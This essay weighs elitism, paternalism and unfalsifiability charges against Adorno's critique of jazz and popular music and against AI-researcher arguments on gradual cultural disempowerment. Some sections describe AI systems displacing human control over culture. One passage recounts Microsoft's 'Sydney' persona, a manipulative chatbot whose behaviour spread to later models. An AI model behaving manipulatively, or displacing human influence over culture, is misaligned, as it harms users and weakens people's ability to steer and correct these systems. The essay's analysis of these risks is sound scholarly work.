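# The elitism and paternalism objection to critiques of mass culture and of AI-made culture

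## The two critiques and the three charges against them

Critics of mass culture have often argued that films, songs and broadcasts can harm the people who enjoy them. The usual reply is that these critics are elitist, because they put the taste of a small educated group in place of everyone else's, and paternalistic, because they claim to know what is good for people better than those people do. The best-known target of this objection is the German philosopher Theodor Adorno, who wrote against jazz and popular music from the 1930s on. A newer target is the argument, made by some AI researchers, that as machines take over the making and spreading of culture, it could stop serving people even while they like it.

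Adorno and Max Horkheimer set out the older critique in *The Culture Industry* (1944), while both were in exile in California. The culture industry is their name for film, radio, music and magazines that companies produce on standard patterns and sell to a mass audience. They claim that its products are essentially alike, with just enough variation to give every income group something to buy. They argue that these films and hit songs prescribe each reaction in advance and leave the audience nothing to work out, so leisure comes to resemble the mechanical work people wanted a rest from. They reject popularity as a defence because the industry helped create the demand it meets. The public's favourable attitude, they write, "is a part of the system and not an excuse for it". Adorno explains in a later essay, *Culture Industry Reconsidered*, that they had used "mass culture" in their drafts but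 dropped it because it suggested a culture that the masses had made for themselves.

### Culture without human hosts

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from a different worry, that humans will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them in each, without a sudden takeover. They call this gradual disempowerment. The culture chapter of a longer version, released in January 2025, describes what one can call cultural disempowerment, in which people lose the ability to steer culture and it may stop serving them.

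The argument is evolutionary. Songs, beliefs, customs and stories compete for people's limited attention and memory, and those that spread best are not necessarily good for people. But until now every cultural item has needed human hosts to create it, pass it on and decide that it was worth repeating, so an item that ruins its hosts loses its means of spreading. The Shakers, for example, an American sect that required celibacy, have almost died out.

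*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026), a policy paper that builds on the same argument, calls this limit on harm a "weak but real guardrail", and harmful customs have persisted despite it. Smoking kills people decades after they have taught it to their friends. Foot-binding lasted for centuries in China, since women with bound feet could still raise daughters and bind their daughters' feet. The need for hosts weeds out customs that stop people from living, having children or recruiting others, but it still allows customs that make people miserable.

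AI could take over each of the hosts' jobs. A song generator makes items, a chatbot carries them when it repeats an idea to millions of users, and a recommender system selects which ones people meet next. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), a research review, recommenders put hidden constraints on what people discover, and moderation systems meant to reduce harmful conflict may also remove productive disagreements. Once machines do all three jobs, an item can spread even if it leaves its human audience unable to pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI can produce and try out variants far faster than people can, so a society may not have time to learn which ones to be wary of.

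Sahoo's real-world example is Sydney, a volatile and manipulative persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney were entering the training data of later models, and researchers showed that they could prompt other companies' models into similar behaviour. Sahoo reads this as a cultural strain that the training loop spread without human help. That seems too strong, because users coaxed the persona out and journalists wrote about it, so people did much of the spreading.

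Full replacement may come late. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of chatbot use, describes an earlier stage in which people working alone compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If the teams win because they are more efficient, but the values in their output drift from those of people working alone, then the values in culturally important work drift too, even though humans still nominally do it.

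The January version distinguishes two outcomes. Under relative disempowerment, human culture thrives but is marginal. People go on writing, singing and arguing, but most culture comes from AI systems and has little to do with humans. Someone who looked only at a thriving village choir would see no loss. Under absolute disempowerment, the culture that people themselves live in no longer serves them, and they cannot reverse this.

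### Where the argument meets the objection

The idea of absolute disempowerment depends on culture being able to harm people who like it, but the January version is inconsistent about what counts as harm. The chapter first defines culture as aligned to the extent that it satisfies what humans want. By that measure, a culture full of machine-made songs that everyone adores is very well aligned. A footnote adds the caveat that culture shapes what people want, so a change in culture can also change the standard used to judge it. Later, the chapter uses "human welfare" as the standard instead, and predicts cultural patterns that are both appealing and deeply harmful.

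The same inconsistency appears in the summaries. The January abstract refers to society's implicit alignment with "human interests", while the ICML abstract has "human preferences". The lay summary of *Position*, directly below the ICML abstract, returns to "human interests" and adds "human flourishing".

On a charitable reading, Kulveit and colleagues argue that what people wanted was a passable sign of what was good for them while culture depended on reasonably healthy people to carry it on, and that the sign becomes unreliable when this dependence ends. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues similarly that, for AI in general, preferences are informative about people's values and can stand in for them, but are the wrong thing to aim at. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would explain why culture could appeal to people without being good for them, and unlike Adorno and Horkheimer's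 explanation, it does not depend on a theory of capitalism.

Two difficulties remain. First, culture's dependence on human hosts only ever ensured that people were fit enough to pass it on, so it cannot have tied their wants very closely to their welfare. Second, a reason to expect a gap between wants and welfare does not show that one exists. To show a gap in a particular case, a critic has to say what welfare consists of and then maintain that people who report having a good time lack it. The point in the footnote makes this harder, because the culture being criticized has helped to form the wants of anyone who might testify.

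Suppose a listener switches from recordings by human musicians to AI-generated songs and enjoys them more. AI makes the songs and very likely picks them. They still have to please a human listener, but they no longer have to provide a musician with an income.

### Elitism, paternalism, unfalsifiability

Anyone who says that something has gone wrong for this listener can expect three complaints, usually in one breath.

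The elitism charge is that the critic presents the taste of a small educated group as a standard for everyone. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) brings a mild form of it against people who dismiss AI-made content as slop. The paper cites as a precedent the critic Clement Greenberg, who in 1939 condemned commercial kitsch as a parasite on mature culture. His examples included Tin Pan Alley songs, which people now call the Great American Songbook, and Norman Rockwell, who now has a museum. These cases show that critics can misjudge low forms, but not how often they do, because they leave out the kitsch of 1939 that stayed forgotten. *Dream machine* (2026) makes the elitism charge much more bluntly, describing an "established elite" that calls AI-assisted work soulless because it threatens their position as gatekeepers.

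A critic can deserve this charge without deserving the other two. A reviewer who calls the listener's songs worthless because their harmony is simpler than Schubert's is a snob. But anyone with the scores can check the claim about harmony, and the reviewer has no plan to stop anyone from listening. The evolutionary argument doesn't rank any music above any other, so there is little basis for charging it with elitism until someone specifies what "welfare" means.

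A critic is paternalist if they want to override or steer people's choices for their own good, without their consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives compulsory seatbelts as an example. A seatbelt law involves no judgement of taste, and its benefits can be checked against crash statistics, so it is paternalist without being snobbish or untestable. The musical equivalent might be a legal cap on how many hours a day the listener's app may play music of any kind.

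A diagnosis alone interferes with nobody. Kulveit and colleagues do offer some proposals, but they say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Sahoo is more open to the charge of paternalism, having argued that people can't be counted on to notice and contest their own cultural disempowerment, and that new classes of cultural AI should therefore need authorisation before release. Citizens' assemblies would set the terms, which weakens the charge but doesn't remove it, because the listener may not have agreed to what an assembly decides.

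A claim is unfalsifiable if it fits every possible observation. A critic can take a listener's complaints about new songs as evidence that the culture is failing its audience, and the listener's delight as evidence that it has damaged their judgement. Sahoo comes close to making this part of a definition. "Memetic capture", Sahoo's term for AI-driven cultural disempowerment, applies only where people can no longer recognise what has happened to them, and Sahoo calls the process "self-concealing", so people's contentment is fully consistent with the theory.

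Whether evidence could change Adorno's view is less clear than one might expect. *Culture Industry Reconsidered* admits that research had produced no "airtight case" for the regressive effects of particular products, then says that one may assume such effects anyway, since steady drops hollow the stone. This sounds as if no result would change his mind. But between these two statements, Adorno says that an imaginatively designed experiment could do better, which implies that evidence could bear on the claim.

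A theory can also be unfalsifiable without having the other faults. One example is the theory that nobody really enjoys opera, and that people who say they do have picked up the habit from their social class. This theory is flattering to popular taste and includes no proposal for a law, yet no opera-goer's testimony could count against it.

The charge also applies to less of the AI critique than it seems to. Whether machines make and select most of what people hear can be measured, and Sahoo proposes an index for doing so. The further claim, that people are worse off for it while feeling fine, is hard to test. Of the three charges, this is the only one that bears on whether the critique should be believed. A critic can be a snob and still be right about listeners, and the critique may be true even if it gives nobody the right to interfere.

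### Five things that "what people want" can hide

Much of the quarrel runs together things that can vary independently:

- Enjoyment is the pleasure people report or show while they consume something. The listener has more of it than before.
- Revealed preference is what a person is taken to want, going by what the person chooses among the available options. The listener keeps choosing the AI songs.
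- Considered judgement is what a person endorses after reflection, with relevant information and without pressure. Nobody has yet asked the listener for one.
- Interests are what is good for a person, whether or not the person wants it.
- Influence is the ability of people, singly or together, to change which culture comes into being and which of it spreads.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers several of these as possible targets for AI alignment and explains why choices are weak evidence about the rest. Many different sets of wants fit the same behaviour. The listener may play AI songs because they are better, because they are cheaper, or because the app starts them automatically. Choices are also evidence only about the options people have actually faced. The listener has often chosen between two tracks, but never between a town with working musicians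 and one without. People also form adaptive preferences by adjusting what they want to limited options. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on people who, after a life of misfortune, are more easily reconciled to having little. The listener's contentment might be an example if the app has gradually stopped offering much else.

Considered judgement looks like a natural fix, though an incomplete one. Gabriel discusses a similar standard, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, and notes the drawback that someone has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences people actually show. Because the informed preferences are hypothetical, a critic could supply them for the listener. Asking the listener to reflect and answer reduces that risk, but the answer may still conflict with the listener's interests, because a well-informed person can calmly endorse something harmful.

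Gabriel is fairly optimistic about agreement on what people's interests are, and holds that most people accept a core that includes health, security, education, autonomy and social relationships. That agreement is little help in judging a playlist. Nothing on the list favours a human chorus over a generated one unless the change in listening affects the listener's autonomy or friendships, which is a question of fact about that listener.

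Whether the listener's new music counts as aligned depends on how the January version's opening definition uses "what humans want". If the phrase means revealed preference, the music is aligned and there is nothing to explain, but if it means considered judgement, the question stays open until someone asks the listener.

Influence differs from the other four because it is a fact about people's position, and a person can gain one kind of influence while losing another. A listener with a song generator can get a song about the street outside within minutes, and so has more say over their own music than radio audiences had. But the listener may have less say than before over what the neighbours hear, or over whether anyone nearby can still make a living from the trumpet. Relative disempowerment is a loss of this second kind of influence, and it can happen while enjoyment, choice, judgement and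 interests all stay the same or improve. In that case, whether the loss harms anyone depends on whether influence is worth having for its own sake.

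## Adorno on jazz and popular music, and why he was called elitist

Adorno came to popular music as a trained musician. He studied composition with Alban Berg in Vienna in 1925 and, as Richard Leppert recounts in the introduction to *Essays on Music*, published dozens of concert and opera reviews before his first philosophical essay. In 1933 the Nazi government revoked his right to teach. He left for England the next year and for New York in 1938, where he worked on music for the Princeton Radio Research Project. He wrote much of his work on jazz and hit songs during these years abroad. In it he moves from how the songs are put together to what he thinks they do to people, and he has less evidence as he gets further from the music.

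### From the song to the listener

Adorno makes the argument most fully in *On Popular Music* (1941), which he wrote in English with George Simpson's assistance. He begins with the standardized form of hit songs. The chorus has thirty-two bars, the melody stays within an octave and one note, and even the subject comes from a short list that includes mother songs, home songs and laments for a lost girl. Each part has to begin and end with the same plain chords. A songwriter can be adventurous in between, but this has no consequences for the rest of the song.

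Adorno argues that details have consequences in Beethoven's music. The second theme in the introduction to the Seventh Symphony sounds lyrical because it contrasts with the first, and would be insignificant on its own. But the opening of a hit song's chorus could be swapped with countless others, and listeners could still follow the song.

Adorno distinguishes popular from serious music by whether a listener could replace one detail with another without changing the sense of the whole. He insists that the difference has nothing to do with difficulty, and he rejects the terms "lowbrow and highbrow" for it. By his account, the melody of "Deep Purple", a hit of the time, is harder to follow than most of Haydn's, and the songwriters of Tin Pan Alley used more kinds of chord than the Viennese classics did.

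Popular songs became standardized through competition. When one song succeeded, hundreds of others imitated it, and a few large companies then fixed the winning formula and excluded whatever departed from it. Adorno admits that this differed from the standardization of cars, because people still wrote songs by hand and the formula saved no money. He attributes it to publishers' need for songs that caught listeners' attention but also sounded natural to people who had grown up on nursery rhymes and hymns.

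Adorno uses the term pseudo-individualization for the surface variation, such as an odd chord or a "dirty" note, that publishers and bands add to a standard product. This variation makes the product seem individual and hides how little has changed. He says the same of the choice between bands. Fans of Benny Goodman and fans of Guy Lombardo believed they had chosen between two kinds of music, and Adorno compares their choice to filling in a multiple-choice questionnaire.

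In the music trade, "plugging" meant promoting a song by playing it over and over until it became a hit. According to Adorno, the listener first has a vague sense of having heard the tune before, then places it, then identifies it as "Night and Day", a song that everyone knows. The listener is pleased to have recognized it, feels a kind of ownership, and finally credits the song with the pleasure, concluding that it must be good. Frequent broadcasts also persuade people that a song is already popular, so plugging helps to produce the popularity that seems to justify it.

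Finally, Adorno argues in *On the Fetish-Character in Music and the Regression of Listening* (1938) that people who hear little but standardized music lose both the freedom to choose their music and the capacity to perceive it consciously. In a passage quoted in PopMatters' *Adorno for pop critics*, he calls value judgements "a fiction" for anyone hemmed in by standardized musical goods, because there is no real difference left to judge. In *Perennial Fashion—Jazz* (1953), collected in *Prisms*, he calls educators naive for expecting better programmes to awaken better tastes, since audiences angrily reject serious changes.

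Adorno accepts that people want this music, but he explains their desire for it by their jobs. Repetitive work leaves people bored, so they look for something new, but it also leaves them too tired for the effort that anything really new would require. A hit song gives them a little stimulation without effort. This kind of leisure restores them for work, and they end up clamouring for music they were going to get anyway.

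The 1941 essay complicates the usual picture of Adorno's contempt for the public. He says passive acceptance can't account for the frenzy of the jitterbugs, the most devoted swing fans. In his view, they half know that something is wrong with their pleasure and have to work themselves up to drown out the suspicion. He argues that turning oneself into an insect takes energy that a person might instead use to become fully human. Adorno thus credits the fans with more will and insight than the word "dupe" would allow, but his account also lets him discount anything they might tell him.

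### Thirty-two bars and a solo

George Gershwin's "I Got Rhythm" is a good test because jazz musicians have used its chords for many other pieces. The version they usually play has four eight-bar phrases. The first two are nearly the same, the third (the bridge) moves to other chords, and the fourth brings back the first. A band typically plays the tune once, then repeats the chords while soloists take turns inventing new melodies over them.

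Adorno argues that the jazz soloist has very little freedom. The chords are fixed in advance, so the soloist can only decorate them. In older jazz the band would stop for a "break", a couple of bars in which one player seems to play freely. Adorno calls the break a disguised cadence because it does the job of the stock chords that close a phrase. In his view, when the player bends a note, listeners silently correct it. The audience gets the thrill of disorder without losing its place, and one soloist's eight bars could replace another's without harming the song.

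Adorno is right that the chords repeat every thirty-two bars. Witkin (2000), in *Why Did Adorno "Hate" Jazz?*, reports a reply from the philosopher Theodore Gracyk, who points out that Charlie Parker built "Constellation" and several other pieces on "I Got Rhythm". Gracyk thinks the song no more confined Parker than sonata form confined Beethoven.

Adorno had already answered a version of this reply. When a manual on how to write and sell hits compared the song pattern to the sonnet, he objected that the commercial pattern came from outside the music and was meant to channel people's reactions. Beethoven, by contrast, transforms the forms he borrows. In the Fifth Symphony he uses a minuet scheme, in which the opening section simply returns, but he rescores the return so that it sounds like a shadow of the opening.

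The disagreement is therefore about whether a detail in a solo can change the meaning of the music around it. The chords of "I Got Rhythm" stay the same, but a soloist can play across the breaks between phrases, or return in the third chorus to a figure from the first and transform it. A listener who follows the solo line hears development, and might well notice if an engineer spliced in eight bars from another player. Adorno looks for development in the relation between detail and harmonic frame, but a jazz soloist may create it within the solo line.

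The German music journalist Joachim-Ernst Berendt tried to settle part of the question with recordings. In *Pro and contra Jazz*, his 1953 exchange with Adorno in the journal *Merkur*, he cites sessions at which Louis Armstrong or Charlie Parker had to record the same piece several times in one day. Record companies later released the different takes, and according to Berendt, the players did not repeat themselves for even one bar.

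This is strong evidence against Adorno's statement, in the 1953 essay, that musicians plan their apparent spontaneity in advance with machinelike precision. It is weaker evidence against his other claim, that the scheme shows through even when the improvisation is real, because ten different solos could all be decoration. But rehearsal wouldn't prove Adorno right either, because a prepared solo can still develop, as a prepared sonata does. The British jazz musician Humphrey Lyttelton, whom Berendt cites elsewhere, held that improvisation without any preparation hardly exists in good jazz. Adorno largely exposed a publicity myth about improvisation here, and the quality of the music doesn't depend on that myth.

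### The facts about jazz

Some of Adorno's factual claims were wrong when he made them. He wrote in 1953 that even real improvisers had only popular songs to work with. Gracyk's counter-examples include "Weather Bird", which Armstrong recorded in 1928 on a sixteen-bar tune by the bandleader King Oliver. Later, some musicians stopped using song forms. On Ornette Coleman's *Free Jazz* (1960), up to eight people improvise together for thirty-six minutes without a song's chord sequence.

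One excuse for Adorno is that he was writing about different music. The musicologist J. Bradford Robinson argues that "jazz" in 1920s Germany meant a local kind of commercial dance music, and that Adorno's essays make far more sense as observations of that music. Van der Aa, in *According to Adorno*, adds that musicians there learned solo breaks by rote, so a listener could reasonably conclude that improvisation was a sham.

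Adorno's narrow acquaintance with jazz excuses only his early views. Evelyn Wilcock, whose research Witkin draws on, found that jazz was everywhere in Oxford in 1934. A department store where students went for morning coffee played "Mood Indigo" and "Tiger Rag". Adorno discusses "Tiger Rag" and Duke Ellington in *On Jazz* (1936). He then spent more than a decade in the United States and lived until 1969 without substantially changing his mind. Witkin also notes that Adorno analysed particular works by Mahler and Berg but never did anything comparable for jazz. That is harder to excuse than a narrow acquaintance with the music, since he could have studied recordings.

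His treatment of jazz's Black origins is worse. In 1936 he called the connection between jazz and genuine Black music highly questionable, and wrote that a Black musician's skin served as a colour effect, like the silver of the saxophone. He later withdrew part of this. In a 1942 encyclopedia entry, which the Philosophy of Jazz website reprints in *Adorno's critique of jazz*, he traced jazz partly to spirituals and blues. In the 1953 essay he also accepted that jazz had African elements, though he called the authentic ones hard to isolate. So Witkin's statement that Adorno held to his views on the subject all his life is a little too strong. But Adorno never conceded that these origins gave jazz any power of resistance. He argued that spirituals were slave songs that combined a lament over unfreedom with a confirmation of it.

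Berendt was outraged. He wrote that white people had deliberately kept Black people as slaves and servants, and now Adorno accused their music of a readiness for blind obedience. Adorno replied that he was largely responsible for *The Authoritarian Personality*, a well-known American study of prejudice, and that it was grotesque to defend Black people against the white arrogance of a man whom Hitler had driven out. He said he wanted to protect them from the humiliation of having their powers of expression passed off as a clown act. This is a fair answer to a charge about his motives, but it does not support his reading of the music, and it leaves out what Black musicians thought they were doing.

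Berendt also objected to Adorno's comparison of jazz fans to the followers of totalitarian movements. He said that people had lived in fear under the Nazis, and were living in fear again in East Germany, because they liked jazz. Adorno answered that he had mentioned the bans on jazz himself. He thought jazz could train people to conform even if a regime banned it.

### Whose music supplies the measure

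Adorno's comparison has two ends, the Beethoven symphony and the factory, and critics have objected to both.

Gracyk argues that Adorno judged jazz as if it were composed music and so found it lacking. In the classical tradition the performer serves the score, whereas jazz musicians have more often thought of their history as a history of performances. They also cultivate a personal sound, so people who know the music can often tell saxophonists apart by tone alone, which is very hard to do with orchestral violinists. Adorno looked for relations among written notes and so noticed little of this. Berendt makes a similar point about rhythm. Adorno criticized jazz for its unchanging beat, but the beat doesn't change in a Bach movement either, and Berendt concluded that Adorno was judging jazz by the standards of Romantic music.

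In *Adorno Meets the Cadillacs*, whose title refers to both the car and a 1950s doo-wop group, Bernard Gendron questions how far a song resembles a manufactured object. Wilke, in *Torn Halves of an Integral Freedom*, takes the article as a sign of renewed interest in reconciling two hostile positions, the "elitist stance" of the critical theorist and the attitude of the consumer. Wilke's best example of the elitist stance is the early Adorno.

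Witkin thinks Adorno judged jazz by an egalitarian standard, not out of snobbery. On this reading, Adorno heard music as a model of society, in which the notes and motifs stand for individuals and the finished piece for the social whole. In good music, as in a good society, the whole grows out of how the individuals act on one another and is not imposed from above. Jazz sounded to him like people making small gestures of protest over a drumbeat they could not alter.

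Okiji (2015), a dissertation on jazz and Adorno, accepts this ideal but holds that Adorno misapplied it, arguing that the way jazz musicians work together lets each person's individuality thrive within a collective. The bassist Charles Mingus described working in this way. He played the framework of a piece to his musicians on the piano, gave them rows of notes to use against each chord, and let them choose their own notes in their own style. If a Beethoven symphony can represent a free society, musicians who negotiate the music among themselves can represent one at least as well.

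Critics who call Adorno elitist have plenty to quote. He describes ordinary fans as vague and inarticulate and says that girls have trained themselves to faint at the sound of a crooner. In 1936 he wrote, "The more democratic jazz is, the worse it becomes." That sentence is less damning in context, because he goes on to argue that the democracy is an illusion created by publishers and radio stations. In the same essay, he says that jazz served the upper class first of all, and that the rich were psychologically as mutilated as the people they dominated.

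He was also hard on educated taste. In an essay next to the one on jazz in *Prisms*, he argues that Bach's devotees enjoy the order in the music because it lets them submit to something, which is very close to what he says about jitterbugs. He attacked Wagner and Stravinsky, and had serious doubts about the twelve-tone method of Schoenberg, the composer he most admired. Witkin cites Andreas Huyssen's argument that the main ideas of the culture industry theory were already in Adorno's work on Wagner, before he encountered American mass culture. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who knew him well, called him "anti-elitist".

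Adorno replies to the charge of elitism in *Culture Industry Reconsidered* (1963). He writes that the customer is not king, and is the industry's object rather than its subject. Companies study what people are like, assume that they can't change, and sell them more of the same. If anyone despises the public, he argues, it is the film producers who say that their pictures must suit eleven-year-olds. He adds that commerce damages both high and low art. High art loses its seriousness when people calculate its effect, and low art loses the rebelliousness it once had. He suspects that the warning against snobbery serves to keep people from asking about quality, since something isn't good just because millions of people listen to it.

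Michael J. Thompson went further in 2010 and defended the critique of jazz itself, in an article titled *Th. W. Adorno Defended against His Critics, and Admirers*. Many admirers treat the jazz essays as an embarrassing lapse, but Witkin shows that the essays apply the same principles as the work they admire. Anyone who accepts Adorno's philosophy but rejects the jazz essays therefore has to explain what went wrong when he applied it to jazz.

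This defence clears Adorno of thinking that educated people have better taste because they are educated, but not fully of elitism, if that means making a small group's taste the standard for everyone. He took his model of musical freedom from the Austro-German composers and never seriously asked whether another tradition might have its own model. Few of the people he wrote about had had the chance to learn to hear what he heard in Beethoven.

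### Whether anything could count against him

Berendt also objected to Adorno's logic, since at least one of his three descriptions of jazz would fit any piece of music. If jazz expresses freedom, Adorno calls it a gesture of rebellion. If it expresses fitting in, he calls it blind obedience. If it does both, he brings in a sadomasochistic type who rebels against the father while secretly admiring him.

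In the essays, Adorno also treats improvisation, which looks like a departure from the formula, as the formula in disguise. When musicians abandon popular songs and a steady beat, he says they are recycling what serious composers did earlier. Angry fans, he says, direct at the critic the hatred they ought to feel for the people who deceive them. Listeners who pay no attention also confirm his theory, since he thinks inattention is one of the effects of popular music.

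People in the music trade pointed out that nobody could reliably manufacture a hit. Large publishers had turned down the song "Capri", but a small one published it and it became one of the biggest successes of its time. Adorno granted in 1936 that success was as unpredictable as the stock market, but he attributed this to the social system, which he said allows chance in particular cases while controlling the general direction. That could be true, but it means that neither a planned hit nor an unplanned one can count as evidence against his theory.

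*The Culture Industry* says that public approval is part of the system, and the remark contains a good point. If a company has spent heavily on making people like something, their liking it is poor evidence that the company merely served an existing wish. It doesn't follow that their liking it is evidence of harm. A person can come to love a song because the radio played it every day, and there may be nothing wrong with that love. Adorno tends to infer the harm from the company's influence without a separate argument. According to *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination*, he disagreed with colleagues on the radio project over much the same issue, because he regarded listeners' supposedly spontaneous reactions as preconditioned.

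Adorno sometimes suggested ways to test his claims. A footnote in *On Popular Music* proposes filming jitterbugs with synchronized sound to see whether they move to the syncopations they claim to be crazy about or only to the underlying beat. If they followed the beat, he says, this would be a further sign that their enthusiasm is partly make-believe. This is a decent experiment that researchers could have run in 1941. But he doesn't say what he would conclude if the dancers followed the syncopations, and he could easily have fit that result to his theory by saying they had learned the syncopations as thoroughly as the beat.

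### What is left of the argument

If Adorno was a snob, that would explain why he wanted to believe that hit songs were interchangeable, but whether they are depends on the songs. Anyone could test the claim by counting bars in a few hundred song sheets, without knowing who first made it.

Snobbery matters more when the evidence is the critic's own listening. Adorno reports that all these pieces sound alike, but someone who dislikes a kind of music and has not learned to listen to it will probably miss differences that its fans hear at once. Most people have had this experience with some genre. His prejudice is therefore a good reason to distrust his reports of sameness, but not his account of how publishers promoted songs, which rests on other evidence.

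That account holds up best. Popularity after heavy promotion by a few large companies is weak evidence of what people would have chosen from a wider range, and this argument doesn't depend on Adorno's musical tastes. The case of "Capri" shows only that the companies' control was incomplete. His description of the ordinary dance music of his time also holds up fairly well. The historian Eric Hobsbawm said Adorno had written "some of the stupidest pages ever written about jazz", yet Hobsbawm's own picture of the pop industry, with its endless supply of nearly identical young men with gleaming teeth, is close to Adorno's. Witkin notes that neither Hobsbawm nor Gracyk seriously denies the link between jazz and commercial song in the 1930s and 1940s.

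The idea that people mistake recognition for quality survives as a hypothesis, since it makes the testable prediction that repetition alone will make people like a song more. But Adorno needed more than this. He accepts that recognition also plays a part in understanding a Beethoven sonata, so to show that listeners stop at recognition only with popular music, he has to claim that a hit contains nothing else to discover. That may be true of the weakest songs, but it looks false for Charlie Parker's recordings.

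The errors about jazz most weaken Adorno's picture of a closed system. If standardized music left musicians and listeners unable to produce or hear anything else, bebop should not have happened. The musicians who created it in the 1940s had grown up with the hits, and many had worked in swing bands. Adorno could answer that the mass audience didn't follow them, and jazz did become less popular as it moved away from dance music. But some people with ordinary listening habits did follow them.

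Witkin's own theory explains this better. The industry is good at processing and selling styles but poor at inventing them, so it has to keep drawing on what people create outside its control. By selling those styles, it also passes them on to new groups, who may use them in ways no company planned. Witkin calls this theory conjectural, and it needs the kind of research into everyday life that Adorno rarely did. Some of that research exists for other media. When Janice Radway interviewed American readers of romance novels for *Reading the Romance* (1984), many described reading as a way to claim time for themselves against the demands of their families.

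## The view that people are the best judges of the culture they want

Radway asked romance readers what they got from the books and took their answers seriously. Many economists and some sociologists hold, as a principle, that people's choices are the best available evidence of what culture is worth to them, and that nobody else has the standing to overrule those choices. The first claim draws on a theory of choice, while the second is a moral claim, and a person can accept either without the other.

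### What a choice reveals

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone. If someone buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they reveal that they prefer the one they bought. In the lecture notes *Revealed Preference*, Zheng (2020) stresses that this definition depends on what consumers do, not on what they think.

Samuelson's consistency condition, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference, rules out contradictory choices. Suppose a person buys basket x at prices p, when basket y would have cost no more (p·y ≤ p·x). If the same person later buys y at prices q, x must have cost more than y at those prices (q·x > q·y). Otherwise they have revealed that they prefer x to y and also y to x.

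Zheng gives a numerical example that breaks the rule. Here the two goods are songs and films:

| Prices | Cost of 10 songs and 1 film | Cost of 5 songs and 4 films | What the person buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: songs $2, films $2 | $22 | $18 | 10 songs and 1 film |
| April: songs $1, films $2 | $12 | $13 | 5 songs and 4 films |

In March the buyer turned down the basket with more films, although it cost less than the other one. In April the same buyer chose it even though the other basket was a dollar cheaper. No single stable ranking explains both purchases. The buyer may have been careless, or may have come to like films more in between, and the figures can't show which.

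With three or more goods, choices can also form a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, even though no two of them contradict each other directly. A stricter condition, the strong axiom, rules out circles of any length. People behave as if they were following one consistent ranking if and only if they satisfy this axiom.

The theory also supports the conclusion that people who can still afford what they used to buy, but now choose something else, are better off by their own ranking. Suppose every human recording the listener used to play is still on the app at the same price. The listener could go back to them but doesn't, so by this reasoning the AI songs are an improvement. The argument doesn't require a theory of music or an opinion about the listener's character.

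But the argument requires the old basket to remain available, as Zheng points out. Recordings meet this condition fairly easily, but a weekly gig in the local bar may not, because it ends if enough other people stop coming. The argument also assumes that people's ranking of the options has stayed the same, which critics of mass culture dispute.

Consistent choices also don't show why the listener makes them, as Gabriel pointed out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed Samuelson in removing mental states from the idea of preference. Even if they had, they would need a moral premise from outside the theory to conclude that a society ought to give people what they choose.

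### The consumer as sovereign

The English economist William Harold Hutt popularised the term "consumers' sovereignty" in 1936. In its moral form, this is the principle that we should judge an economy by how well it satisfies the wants of its consumers. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, finds that Hutt was mainly concerned with who holds power in a free society and paid only passing attention to maximising welfare. Hutt mostly didn't defend the principle by saying that consumers know best.

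Hutt could therefore concede a lot to the critics. As Desmarais-Tremblay recounts in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty*, he accepted that other people shape our tastes, deplored the "appalling taste" of his day and doubted the social value of persuasive advertising. He still held that a liberal must tolerate "tastes of which we are unable to approve". His case rested on liberty and tolerance, so evidence that people choose badly would not refute it.

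The view that people are the best judges of the culture they want is much harder to refute than the claim that the public is always right. A critic who proves that a song is poor has shown only that the listener has poor taste. To justify overruling the listener, the critic would also have to show why someone else should have that power and would use it well.

Hutt was less clear about whether consumers actually rule. Murray Rothbard complains in the Mises Institute's *The Concept of Consumers' Sovereignty* that Hutt wavers between treating their sovereignty as a fact and as an ideal that producers can violate. When Adorno wrote that the customer is not king, he was denying the fact, so a defender of the ideal could agree with him and ask for more competition.

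The economist Jerome Rothenberg, in his encyclopedia entry *Consumer Sovereignty*, distinguishes that ideal from freedom of choice. A planner could use questionnaires to find out what people want and then produce it, which would respect their wants without giving them a market. A government could instead decide for itself what to make and let people buy freely from the result. Rothenberg illustrates the difference with commercial television, where viewers choose their programmes freely and may think they are voting for what gets made, but sponsors care about who buys their products. Similarly, if advertising pays for the listener's app, the listener's choice of songs matters to the company mostly as a way to sell something else.

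Rothenberg also lists conditions under which buyers can safely look after themselves: information is easy to get, competition is strong, and a mistake does little damage. A song meets all three well, unlike a surgical operation, which meets none. Listeners can find out what a song is like in three minutes, they have millions of others to choose from, and a bad one does them no harm. The case for trusting people's judgement is therefore stronger for culture than for most other things they buy, at least when they judge one song at a time. It is harder for people to learn by trial and error how twenty years of listening affects them, because they can't repeat those years.

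### Galbraith's demons and Hayek's novels

Economists justified ever-growing production by pointing to the wants it satisfied. In *The Affluent Society* (1958, updated edition 1998), John Kenneth Galbraith argued that this justification fails if production also creates those wants.

Galbraith imagined a man whom demons attack every morning, filling him with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware or orange squash. If the man had done nothing to bring the demons on, there would be every reason to find him these goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and each purchase stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith objected to counting the satisfaction of a want as a gain when the process that satisfied it had also created it. He compared people who did so to an onlooker applauding a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel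 itself is turning. He did not object to strange or frivolous wants as such.

Galbraith thought production creates wants in two ways. People want what they see their neighbours have, and companies advertise. The updated edition puts American advertising spending in 1987 at about $110 billion. He argued that a hungry man need never be told that he needs food, so a want that requires advertising can't be very urgent. He called this creation of wants by production the dependence effect, and concluded that a society with higher output may be no better off than one with lower output, since it may just have more wants to satisfy.

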